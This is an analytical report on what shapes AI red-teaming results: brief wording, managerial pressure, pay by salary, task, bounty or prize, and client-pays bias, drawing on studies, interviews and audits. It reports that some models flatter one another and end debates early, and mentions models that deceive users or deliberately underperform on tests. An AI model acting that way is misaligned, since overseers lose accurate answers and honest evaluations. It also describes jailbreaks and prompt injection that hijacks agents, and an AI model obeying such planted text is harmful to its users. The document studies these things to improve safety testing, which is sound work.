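Feffer and colleagues used a statistical model to compare how much the brief and the target affect the odds of success, meaning the number of successful attacks for each failed one. A typical change in the risk named in the brief altered the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target altered them by a factor of about 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeed to begin with, the first change would raise that figure to about 20% and the second to about 21%. The researchers conclude that the choice of what to look for matters nearly as much as the choice of system to examine.

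That conclusion depends heavily on which systems they compared. In an appendix, they add a sixth target, a much better defended model from a company they don't name. This widens the spread between targets, raising the factor of 1.31 to about 5.7. The features of the brief still affect success in the same directions, but the study does not show that a good brief can make up for the difference between a weakly defended model and a strong one.

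The evidence is also better for some features than for others. The researchers assigned the risk and its precision, so each of the five original briefs appeared with every combination. For examples, definitions and length, they could only observe how attacks fared with briefs that already differed. Examples appear only in the briefs from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, and definitions only in those from Meta and the Institute. The 21.7% and 14.4% in the table therefore come from comparing two briefs with three others, which also differ in tone and purpose. Running thousands of attacks makes each brief's success rate more precise, but there are still only five briefs.

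Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their follow-up tests show that it matters. When a stronger model rewrote the briefs and wrote the attacks, the main test no longer showed a clear effect of examples or definitions. The effects became clear again only when the researchers stopped accounting for other differences between the five original briefs. Length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, had no clear effect when they analysed the well-defended model alone.

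A success rate is an imperfect measure of a red team's usefulness because it counts a mild lapse and a dangerous one equally. A brief that leads the attacker to ask for milder things could therefore produce a high success rate while finding little of importance. The experiment involved no people, so it can't show how human red-teamers would respond to the same wording. It also didn't test the effect of pay.

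### What a clean report covers

Even with these reservations, whoever writes the brief sets the limits of what the exercise can find, and a report of no flaws applies only within those limits. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

Suppose a pharmacy chain asks a red team to test its new chatbot for hate speech and incitement to violence. The team makes 2,000 attempts to elicit them, and all fail. This is decent evidence that the chatbot won't produce either, at least under the kinds of attack the team tried. But the chatbot could still give a wrong dose in one of every ten answers about children's medicines. The company could truthfully announce that its chatbot had withstood 2,000 attacks, and many customers would take this to mean that its medical advice was safe.

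A company can get a similar result without leaving out a subject. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five public models, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the brief named physical harm in general, compared with 5.1% when it was about loss of life and 5.3% when it mentioned ricin. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm led to requests the model was well prepared to refuse. A company that wanted a low number could therefore choose a more alarming brief, which would also look like a more serious test.

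The proposed remedy is to publish the instructions with the results or, if the exact wording might help an attacker, to describe them along the thirteen dimensions. Readers could then see which harms nobody had looked for. Likewise, when a contract limits what an outside evaluator may test, publishing those limits would let readers see what the evaluation left out.

### Orders that are not in the brief

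A published brief would not include what a manager says halfway through the exercise. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including employees, contractors, engineers who did red-teaming on the side, and five university researchers.

Testing usually started late. Eleven of the accounts placed it after the software had been built, and four just before release. By then a serious flaw means expensive rework and a missed launch date, so the most important findings are the least welcome. The staff who defend the system during a test are called the blue team. One contractor recalled that by the fifth day of a test his boss had hinted that "we needed to let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later.

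Another contractor described a test of weather prediction software in which his team got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied its data. Managers had at first liked the fake disaster reports the team produced and considered using them for publicity. Once they understood what the attack implied, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it.

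These teams had little authority. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another the red team was four part-time interns. A red-teamer who can't delay a release or appeal to someone above a manager has to rely on the goodwill of the people whose work they criticise.

Written instructions could be just as restrictive. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a similar list, and each member discussed only the words assigned to them. A chatbot could pass this kind of test and still give terrible advice that contained none of the listed words.

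The lists also suited companies that mainly wanted to avoid attention from regulators. A red-teamer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out as long as another company was worse. A company with that aim has no reason to look for harms the regulator hasn't named.

Familiarity with a model's training or with known attacks can also limit what a red team finds. One researcher said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs in the same places they did, which makes both groups more likely to miss the same ones. The expert with the list of terms recalled a manager who told the team to avoid methods already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed those weaknesses. A team following that instruction would miss any that the engineers hadn't fixed.

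Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, while changes are still easy to make. Their interviews can't show how common any of these problems is. The researchers found participants through social networks and referrals, more than half of the participants had under a year's experience, and the managers accused of interfering didn't get to give their side. Companies elsewhere may also behave differently. But the interviews show how a red team can have a reasonable written brief and still learn that certain findings would be unwelcome.

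### Is it enough to tell someone to object?

A manager who wants criticism can order somebody to disagree. In 1587 the Catholic Church formalised this by appointing a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Many organisations have since borrowed the idea, and red-teamers are in a similar position because they are assigned to attack a system. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace a person who really disagrees, and tested this in two experiments that she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

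In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, and all of them favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the others had been written in advance. In some groups everyone appeared to agree, while in others one member argued for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both of these cases.

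Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of the position they already held. Being challenged by someone in an assigned role seems to have made them more confident they were right.

People may discount a devil's advocate because they don't know what that person believes. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this explanation with a management problem and three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one privately agreed with the majority and that another believed what she was arguing, but didn't know the third's opinion. A fourth dissenter believed the same position but had no assigned role. All four used the same script. Participants then proposed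 as many solutions as they could.

Only the dissenter without an assigned role led people to come up with more and better solutions. Being asked to argue a position removed the effect, even when the devil's advocate sincerely held that position and everyone knew it. Nemeth attributes this to people treating a role-player differently, partly because there is no point in trying to change the mind of someone who is playing a part.

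These experiments measured how the audience thought, not whether it reached the right answer, and a compensation award has no right answer. The experiments also gave every dissenter the same words, so they can't show whether an assigned critic searches less thoroughly than a sincere one. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people told to play devil's advocate struggled to argue points they didn't believe and gave weaker or more superficial arguments. They also risked being disliked for constantly opposing their colleagues, which is one reason the paper proposes giving the job to an AI system.

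An assigned critic can still be better than none. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, each team member held a clue that the others lacked, and the team needed all the clues to identify the best option. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that simply talked, but also had more personal conflict. This result doesn't contradict Nemeth's, because the experiment didn't include a sincere dissenter.

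How much a red-teamer's sincerity matters depends on the kind of finding. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in reply to a certain prompt, anyone can check by entering the prompt again, so sincerity hardly matters. But a critic may instead argue that a company's tests are too easy or that its safeguards will fail under untested conditions. Managers have to think about such an objection before they can judge it, and Nemeth's results suggest that they will do so with a less open mind if they regard objecting as the critic's job.

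Nemeth does see promise in one substitute. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes investors who, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing a case against the purchase and then answer questions about it. She compares this to a clone of real dissent. This is her judgement of one company's practice, and no experiment supports it. An AI company could do the equivalent by having the people who want to release a model write the case for holding it back.

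### Telling a model to find fault

We can ask whether a model critic's objections depend on the answer it is reviewing. This is a useful substitute for asking whether the critic is sincere in Nemeth's sense, which nobody can do. *RedDebate* (2025), a system in which several models debate to make their responses safer, includes a "devil" whose prompt tells it to disagree with another model whether or not that model is right. The devil is supposed to point out possible weaknesses, even minor or speculative ones.

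If a devil's advocate follows an instruction to object to every answer, its objection is no evidence that an answer is flawed. When 10% of all answers are flawed, an answer it objects to still has a 10% chance of being flawed. Its arguments may still help a judge who checks each one, but its verdicts should never be included in a count of flaws.

Letting models discuss an answer freely has the opposite risk. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) studied debates between models and found that sycophancy, their tendency to agree with one another, could end a disagreement before they reached the right answer. The debates were then less accurate than a single model working alone. A deployer who adds a second model as a critic may therefore get worse results than without one, unless the instructions protect disagreement without requiring it.

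Instructions about what to look for have large effects too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared three prompts for a model that checks step-by-step reasoning, using examples with known errors. The model detected 31% of omissions (missing steps or facts) with a generic prompt, 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, and 90% with a prompt that told it to concentrate on omissions.

The list didn't increase false alarms, but the targeted prompt raised them from 20% to 50% on sound reasoning, and the model also became worse at detecting contradictions and invented facts. If 10 of 100 pieces of reasoning contain an omission and 90 are sound, the targeted prompt would catch about one more omission than the list and raise 27 more false alarms.

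This result seems to conflict with Feffer and colleagues' finding that naming a specific harm often lowered a red team's success, but the tasks differed. Their attacker had to get a harmful answer from a model that could refuse, and naming the harm may have made refusal more likely. A critic that only reads finished work doesn't face refusals. Both studies show that a critic's performance depends on what the person writing the instructions already suspects. *Critical or Compliant?* calls this a circularity, because the errors that most need detecting are the ones nobody has anticipated.

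A prompt can also suggest how many errors there are. Estimates drift towards a number that somebody has just mentioned, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested prompts that state an expected number of errors and reports that this distorts the model's count. If a deployer writes "there are probably one or two mistakes in this report", perhaps as helpful context, the resulting count is a poor measure of how many mistakes the report contains.

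Information about the author can have a similar effect. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a paper on how models detect security flaws in software, cites earlier work in which models rated identical academic papers higher when the authors came from elite institutions. Experts' names and invented citations also swayed models' judgements, whatever the quality of the evidence. The paper points out that such information could raise or lower the number of flaws a model finds. A note that a long-standing contributor wrote the code might make a model report fewer flaws, while a note that a newcomer wrote it might make the model detect more than it would with no note.

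## How are human red-teamers paid, and what does each form of pay encourage?

How red-teamers are paid affects what they look for, even when their instructions are the same. A salaried red-teamer who spends a month on a suspicion that comes to nothing still gets paid, but a bounty hunter would earn nothing for that month.

### Salaries and company stock

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that employees who red-team usually have secure jobs and understand how the models work. But they may not be free to refuse an assignment, and they may breach a confidentiality agreement if they raise concerns in public. Their employers also don't reward knowledge of languages, history or law. A salaried team may therefore find technical faults quickly but be slow to notice, for example, that a chatbot's jokes in Urdu are insulting.

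A salary can pay for slow work that no single discovery would justify. Engineers in OpenAI's Defense Factory, for example, use the company's own models to find vulnerabilities, reproduce them and test fixes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

An employee can also lose money by finding a serious flaw, because the flaw may delay a release. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this an open problem. It suggests giving red-teamers no stock options in the company and paying them partly for the flaws they find.

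Suppose a red-teamer owns $500,000 of her employer's stock and discovers a flaw. Reporting it would delay the release and cut the stock's value by 2%, costing her $10,000. If she keeps quiet and the flaw later causes a scandal, the stock will fall by 10% and she will lose $50,000. She is financially better off keeping quiet if the chance of a scandal is below 20%. A $5,000 bonus for reporting the flaw lowers that threshold to 10%. Stock gives her a reason to report flaws that are likely to become public and to keep quiet about obscure ones. This incentive could affect how hard red-teamers look for flaws, even if few of them would do the calculation.

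The same paper suggests paying the defenders more if the red team runs out of successful attacks after fewer rounds, to encourage thorough repairs. This bonus would also give the defenders a reason to want a weak red team, like the boss in Ren and colleagues' interviews who hinted that the blue team needed to win.

### Pay by the hour or by the task

Gillespie and colleagues report that companies are increasingly outsourcing red-teaming to vendors, often overseas. Similar platforms hire people to write prompts and grade AI answers. Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* describes a recent PhD graduate who applied to one of them, Mercor, for work at $55 an hour. Mercor ended her contract two weeks after her first project. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working on a project for a leading AI lab saw the client sharply cut the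 time allowed for each task and withhold pay for tasks that ran over.

Both women did general AI training work, but such a time limit would discourage red-teamers from investigating unusual findings. Suppose each task pays $27.50 and allows half an hour. If a red-teamer notices something odd in an answer and spends 90 minutes investigating it, she earns nothing because she ran over. She could have earned $82.50 by completing three ordinary tasks in that time, so it makes more sense for her to submit an ordinary attack on time and move on.

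Paying for every hour worked removes that penalty, but the worker still depends on the client for more hours. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, includes complaints about unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure. A worker who doesn't know how the client measures good work will probably follow the instructions closely and avoid anything that might look like wasted time.

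Paying red-teamers for each successful attack would encourage them to call mild answers harmful if they also graded the results. Anthropic's early crowdworkers both attacked the model and assessed whether its answers were harmful, so they would have had this incentive if they had been paid per success.

The work can also be distressing, because a red-teamer may spend the day trying to get a model to write about child abuse or suicide. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) notes that many contract red-teamers can't get mental health benefits through an employer. It argues that better care might lead to more inventive attacks and more discoveries, but leaves this to future research. If distressed workers avoid the worst topics, the problems they miss will be concentrated where the harm is greatest.

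### What bounties pay for

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that AI developers try bounties for bias and safety flaws, since outsiders had too little incentive to look for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now pay bounties, but for a narrower range of flaws.

Several bounties concern jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offer rewards for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. Under a separate safety bounty, OpenAI (2026) pays for ways to abuse its products, such as prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that hijacks someone else's AI agent. Google's programme concentrates on attacks against users' accounts and data (SecurityWeek,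 *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*).

| Programme | Highest listed reward | What earns it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | An exceptional, critical software vulnerability |
| OpenAI bio bounty, July 2026 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge |
| Anthropic model safety bounty, March 2026 | $35,000 | A novel universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information |
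| Google AI bounty, October 2025 | $20,000 | An attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product |
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | $7,500 | A severe, reproducible form of abuse with a clear remedy |

A bounty hunter who could do any of this work has a strong reason to look for software vulnerabilities, because a critical one in ChatGPT can earn a base bounty of $30,000, four times the maximum in the safety programme.

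OpenAI's safety bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language. It covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, which mainly harm the company. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI also told bounty hunters it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A flaw therefore needs a specific fix to qualify. A hunter may earn nothing for showing that a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, or that it gradually encourages a lonely user's delusions, because such flaws may have no single fix.

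Google also excludes jailbreaks, for reasons given in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid, and there may be infinitely many of them. SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections among the exclusions, but OODA Loop reports that a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door would qualify. Google seems to care more about an attack's effect than its technique.

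These are sensible reasons to limit what a bounty covers, but they relate more to how easily a company can process a report than to how much harm the flaw does. In the first year, Google received over 140 reports on its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change.

### Flaws that are hard to reproduce

OpenAI requires a prompt injection attack to work at least 50% of the time. This spares its staff from investigating flukes, but an attack can be dangerous at a much lower success rate. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, yet if the attacker tried it on 1,000 people, it would hijack about 100 of their agents.

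Google says that when the staff judging a report can't reproduce a failure, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the failure happens about once in a hundred attempts. A company could pay for rare failures if the hunter supplied enough attempts to estimate the rate, but its staff would need many more attempts to check such a report.

Bounties also attract false alarms, because a hunter whose report is rejected usually loses only the time spent writing it, and AI has made that time very short. Suppose a hunter can generate a plausible report in a minute, and one in a hundred earns $500. Each report is then worth $5 on average to the hunter, while the company has to read 99 baseless reports for every real flaw. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, many written with AI, according to Clubic's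 *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

OpenAI now pays a bonus for good evidence, which Clubic reports is 15% for a reproducible demonstration. It has also introduced a five-tier loyalty scheme with larger bonuses at higher tiers. The scheme should encourage skilled hunters to return, but those near the top tier also have more to lose by quarrelling with OpenAI in public.

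### The company as judge

Anthropic decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak is harmful enough to pay for, and uses an internal rubric to set the amount. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI has similar discretion over rewards in its safety bounty. A company can therefore save money by deciding that a flaw is minor. The main restraint is that bounty hunters can work elsewhere. When OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026, it paid the difference to people who had received smaller awards in the previous 30 days.

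The company also decides who may take part. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned that developers who choose their own red-teamers may gain control of the safety evaluation and narrow its focus. It noted that bounty hunters, by contrast, did not need vetting, but hunters in the biology bounties have to apply, and OpenAI asks for their affiliation and experience.

Participants in both companies' biology bounties also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets its participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

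Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working jailbreak might help someone make a biological weapon. But these terms cover much more than dangerous details. If Anthropic rejects a jailbreak as too minor, the hunter can't show it to outsiders and ask whether the decision was fair. The public also can't count how many jailbreaks hunters found in a year.

Google is more open, and sums up its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Hunters must give it time to fix a flaw before they publish, but it doesn't otherwise try to control what they disclose. This is easier for Google because its bounty excludes jailbreaks, the findings its rivals most want to keep private.

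### Ten small flaws or one serious one

Suppose a hunter has a free month and two plans. The first is to look for ten small bugs, each with an 80% chance of earning $300. Fortune (2023) reported that most of the early rewards in OpenAI's security bounty were between $200 and $300. The second plan is to look for a universal jailbreak worth $25,000, with a 5% chance of success. The expected earnings are:

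- ten small bugs: 10 × 0.8 × $300 = $2,400
- one serious flaw: 0.05 × $25,000 = $1,250

The small bugs pay almost twice as much on average. Doubling the larger reward to $50,000, as OpenAI did for its bio bounty in July 2026, raises the expected earnings from the serious flaw to $2,500, slightly more than the small bugs pay.

However, other hunters may be looking for the same flaw. OpenAI's earlier offer of $25,000 was only for the first person to find a universal jailbreak. If there is an even chance that somebody else will find the flaw first, the expected earnings halve, and the reward must exceed $96,000 to pay better than hunting small bugs. A first-finder rule also discourages later hunters from reporting what they found, even though the company could infer from five independent reports that the flaw is easy to find.

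The hunter also risks earning nothing. Even without rivals, that risk is 95% for the serious flaw, but only about one in ten million for the small bugs. Somebody with rent to pay would probably choose the small bugs even if the serious flaw paid more on average. The harm each flaw could do affects the choice only through the reward, unless the hunter cares about the harm for other reasons.

### What happens when the reward rises

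Direct comparisons between forms of pay in AI red-teaming are hard to find, but there is some evidence on the effect of bounty size in software. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies Google's July 2024 increase in rewards, which was up to 200% for the bugs with the highest impact. Google then received more high-value bugs, some from strong researchers who were new to the programme and some from veterans who had redirected their attention.

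This supports the idea that larger rewards encourage hunters to look for serious flaws. But the company's own researchers made the comparison, which covers only that company before and after the change, and other things may have changed at the same time. The veterans' shift also suggests that paying more for one kind of flaw can draw attention away from others.

Research cited in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that higher software bounties went with more reports, but that many organisations received fewer reports over time. The paper also notes that companies find it hard to set rewards because they don't know how much work a bug will take or how many hunters will find the same one. Easy bugs may run out, so a company that keeps its rewards constant can expect fewer reports even if serious flaws remain.

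*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that red-teamers try to get as many harmful requests answered as they can over time, while the company bans their accounts and patches the weaknesses they use. This would show how quickly the company recovers from a successful attack, which a bounty for one universal jailbreak doesn't measure because the hunter has no reason to continue after winning.

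### Fixed fees and grants

A fixed fee pays for an agreed piece of work, whatever the work uncovers. After the first year of its AI bounty, Google planned to give grants to chosen researchers to study jailbreaks and other flaws that the bounty excluded. Google hoped the researchers would also help it work out how to classify these flaws and recognise duplicates. A researcher with a grant can spend a month on the serious flaw in the earlier example without risking a month's income.

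The disadvantage of a fixed fee is that researchers earn nothing for extra effort once they have done enough to satisfy the client. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* therefore advises developers to check that contracted red-teamers have no other reason to hold back. Wanting to be hired again could be such a reason. A modest fee with a bonus for serious findings would cover the researcher's time and still reward persistence, though the company would have to decide which findings were serious.

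AI companies also reward some outside experts with job opportunities or prestige instead of money, according to Gillespie and colleagues. An expert who hopes for a job has a reason to impress the company and perhaps to avoid embarrassing it.

### Prizes

A competition can draw far more people than a company could hire. Anthropic's public jailbreaking challenge in February 2025 attracted 339 participants, who had over 300,000 exchanges with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed all the levels and shared $55,000, which averages about $162 per participant, though most participants earned nothing. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was borderline universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

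In an earlier bounty for a prototype of the same safeguards, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on attacks, by Anthropic's estimate. At Mercor's $55 an hour, those hours would have cost more than $165,000. Anthropic counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Bounties like this favour people who can afford to work unpaid, and may leave out those who know most about harms in poorer communities.

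OpenAI offered a much larger sum, $500,000, in an August 2025 competition to find flaws in its gpt-oss models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, notes that the competition asked for previously unreported vulnerabilities, on topics including models that deceive their users and models that deliberately underperform on tests. Weedon welcomes the competition but points out that it gave little emphasis to familiar harms such as misinformation and child sexual abuse material. It was also unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about or whether it had dealt with them.

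A prize for novelty is good for finding unexpected flaws, but it gives nobody a reason to check whether last year's flaw is still there, which is often what a user most needs to know. Entrants must also impress a panel of judges, so a striking example may do better than a dull but common failure.

### Volunteers and the safe harbour

Volunteers can look for flaws that nobody would pay them to find. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, more than 2,000 people, including novices and children, tried to make large language models produce harmful answers. Gillespie and colleagues think the event showed that a company can bring in a wider range of views than most internal red teams have. They also warn that asking people from marginalised groups to explain their marginalisation can easily become exploitative.

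Organisers sometimes appeal to the consciences of volunteers and bounty hunters. Feffer and colleagues quote 2025 instructions that told participants their contributions "could play a key role" in keeping safety measures up to date. But participants who want to help may still find little that is new. In one early public exercise at OpenAI, they found few safety problems that the internal red team hadn't already noticed, although their submissions did show which attacks were most common.

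Anyone who tests a model without an invitation also takes a personal risk. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid bypassing a model's safeguards. The company may close the researcher's account, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit under anti-hacking laws. A student who needs the same account for a thesis has a good reason to choose a research question less likely to provoke the company.

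In March 2024, a large group of AI researchers and others asked companies in an open letter for a "safe harbour", a commitment not to punish good-faith safety research. They wanted legal protection for researchers who followed the rules for disclosing flaws, and protection from account suspensions. They also wanted independent reviewers to help decide who qualified, so that companies couldn't reserve access for researchers they liked.

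Companies have given red-teamers some protection. In its 2024 bounty terms, OpenAI promises safe harbour for research on model flaws that follows its policy, though it pays no bounty for them. Google's list of prohibited uses has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Anthropic gives accepted bounty hunters free access to a version of its model for authorised red-teaming, which should reduce their risk of a ban.

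In each case, the company still decides what counts as acceptable research, so the protection is most reliable for questions the company already wants answered. A researcher who wants to show that a popular product is unsafe has to trust the company to accept that the work was done in good faith.

### Hiring people who want to stop a release

Some participants in online discussions of AI safety would go further and have companies hire outsiders who strongly want to stop a release. Such an outsider succeeds by finding a dangerous capability, while an employee who finds one makes trouble for colleagues. The argument is strongest for tests where low effort is hard to detect, such as checking whether a model could set up a fraudulent website to steal passwords or secretly sabotage another model.

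The objections to the proposal are mostly practical. A company may not want strangers to know that it has trained a new model, let alone give them access to its technology. Complicated tests also require help from its staff, and the company may be unable to tell whether the outsiders did them well. For simple jailbreaks, critics think companies already have a strong incentive to find them, because a public failure would embarrass a company that had called its model secure. A company could also catch many such failures by giving a limited group of users early access.

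Supporters reply that enough money would overcome some of this. One suggested that a company valued at $30 billion could afford $100 million a year in prizes, or could ask its competitors to do the red-teaming. But prizes would not solve the secrecy problem, and using competitors would make it worse. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public.

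People who want to stop a release may also exaggerate the risk, especially when the estimate depends on their judgement, as it does when they assess how much a model would help a novice build a weapon. The company could have its own employees estimate the same risk separately and examine why the two estimates differ, but it would still have to decide which to believe.

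## Does it bias reviewers to be paid by the party they review?

When a company hires outsiders to criticise its AI system, it chooses its own reviewers and pays them. This report calls that arrangement client-pays. Other fields have long used it. Factories hire the auditors who measure their pollution, lawyers hire the experts who testify for them, and borrowers pay the agencies that grade their debts. Researchers have studied how client-pays affects reviewers' findings in all three fields and have run experiments in two of them.

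### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures emissions from the chimney and waste pipe, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

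Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent engineers from independent colleges to check the auditors' reports by repeating their measurements. Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but these backchecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

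Most of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Some very clean plants got such readings too, probably because making up an ordinary reading was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

### Four changes at once

The experiment, which the researchers ran with the regulator, covered 473 plants over two years. They chose about half at random for a new set of rules:

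- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers backchecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

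| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limits | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many plants as just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. A few dishonest firms that the new rules happened to exclude therefore can't explain the false readings.

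About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for small violations.

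The average reduction is partly due to a few plants under the ordinary rules that had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they think the high readings were genuine.

It is hard to say which of the four changes mattered most, because there were too few plants to test each one separately and each probably depends on the others. If a central fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, lenient auditors will still get the work. Random assignment prevents that, but a plant can bribe its assigned auditor unless someone rechecks the readings. An auditor who can't be dismissed may still skip the measurements if the flat fee is too low to cover them.

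Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been declining, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but no randomly chosen group went without it in the second year, so some other change at the same time could have contributed. Auditors at plants under the ordinary rules also became more accurate after an unexpected backcheck, which is tentative evidence that checking has an effect of its own. Agarwal and colleagues rely on the same principle when they propose that a judge recheck a random sample of the answers a model critic passes.

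### The same file, read for two sides

Fabricating a pollution reading is deliberate, but a reviewer can also favour a client without meaning to. Psychologists who study expert witnesses call this allegiance. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested for it in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two standard tests of how dangerous an offender is. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score real case files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 experts took the training and 108 returned. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defence. Both groups then scored the same offenders.

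One of the tests was the Psychopathy Checklist, on which 30 is the usual cutoff for psychopathy. On all three main files, the prosecution's experts gave scores that averaged about three points higher than those from the defence's experts. The largest difference on any one offender's file was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did.

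The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as a jury might see them. The prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, while ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The bias was weaker on the other test, the Static-99, which requires less judgement.

Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, prosecutors hiring naturally harsh experts can't explain the result. Nobody offered the experts more money for a convenient score. When the researchers later sent participants their scores, the experts tended to think that others were at risk of bias. Those in public service suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. This makes unconscious allegiance the most likely explanation, although some experts may have hoped that a helpful score would bring more work.

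The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side's experts were swayed, or by how much. Both sides paid the same fee. The bias may have come from the money, what the lawyer said, or the feeling of being on a team. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that not every expert showed the bias.

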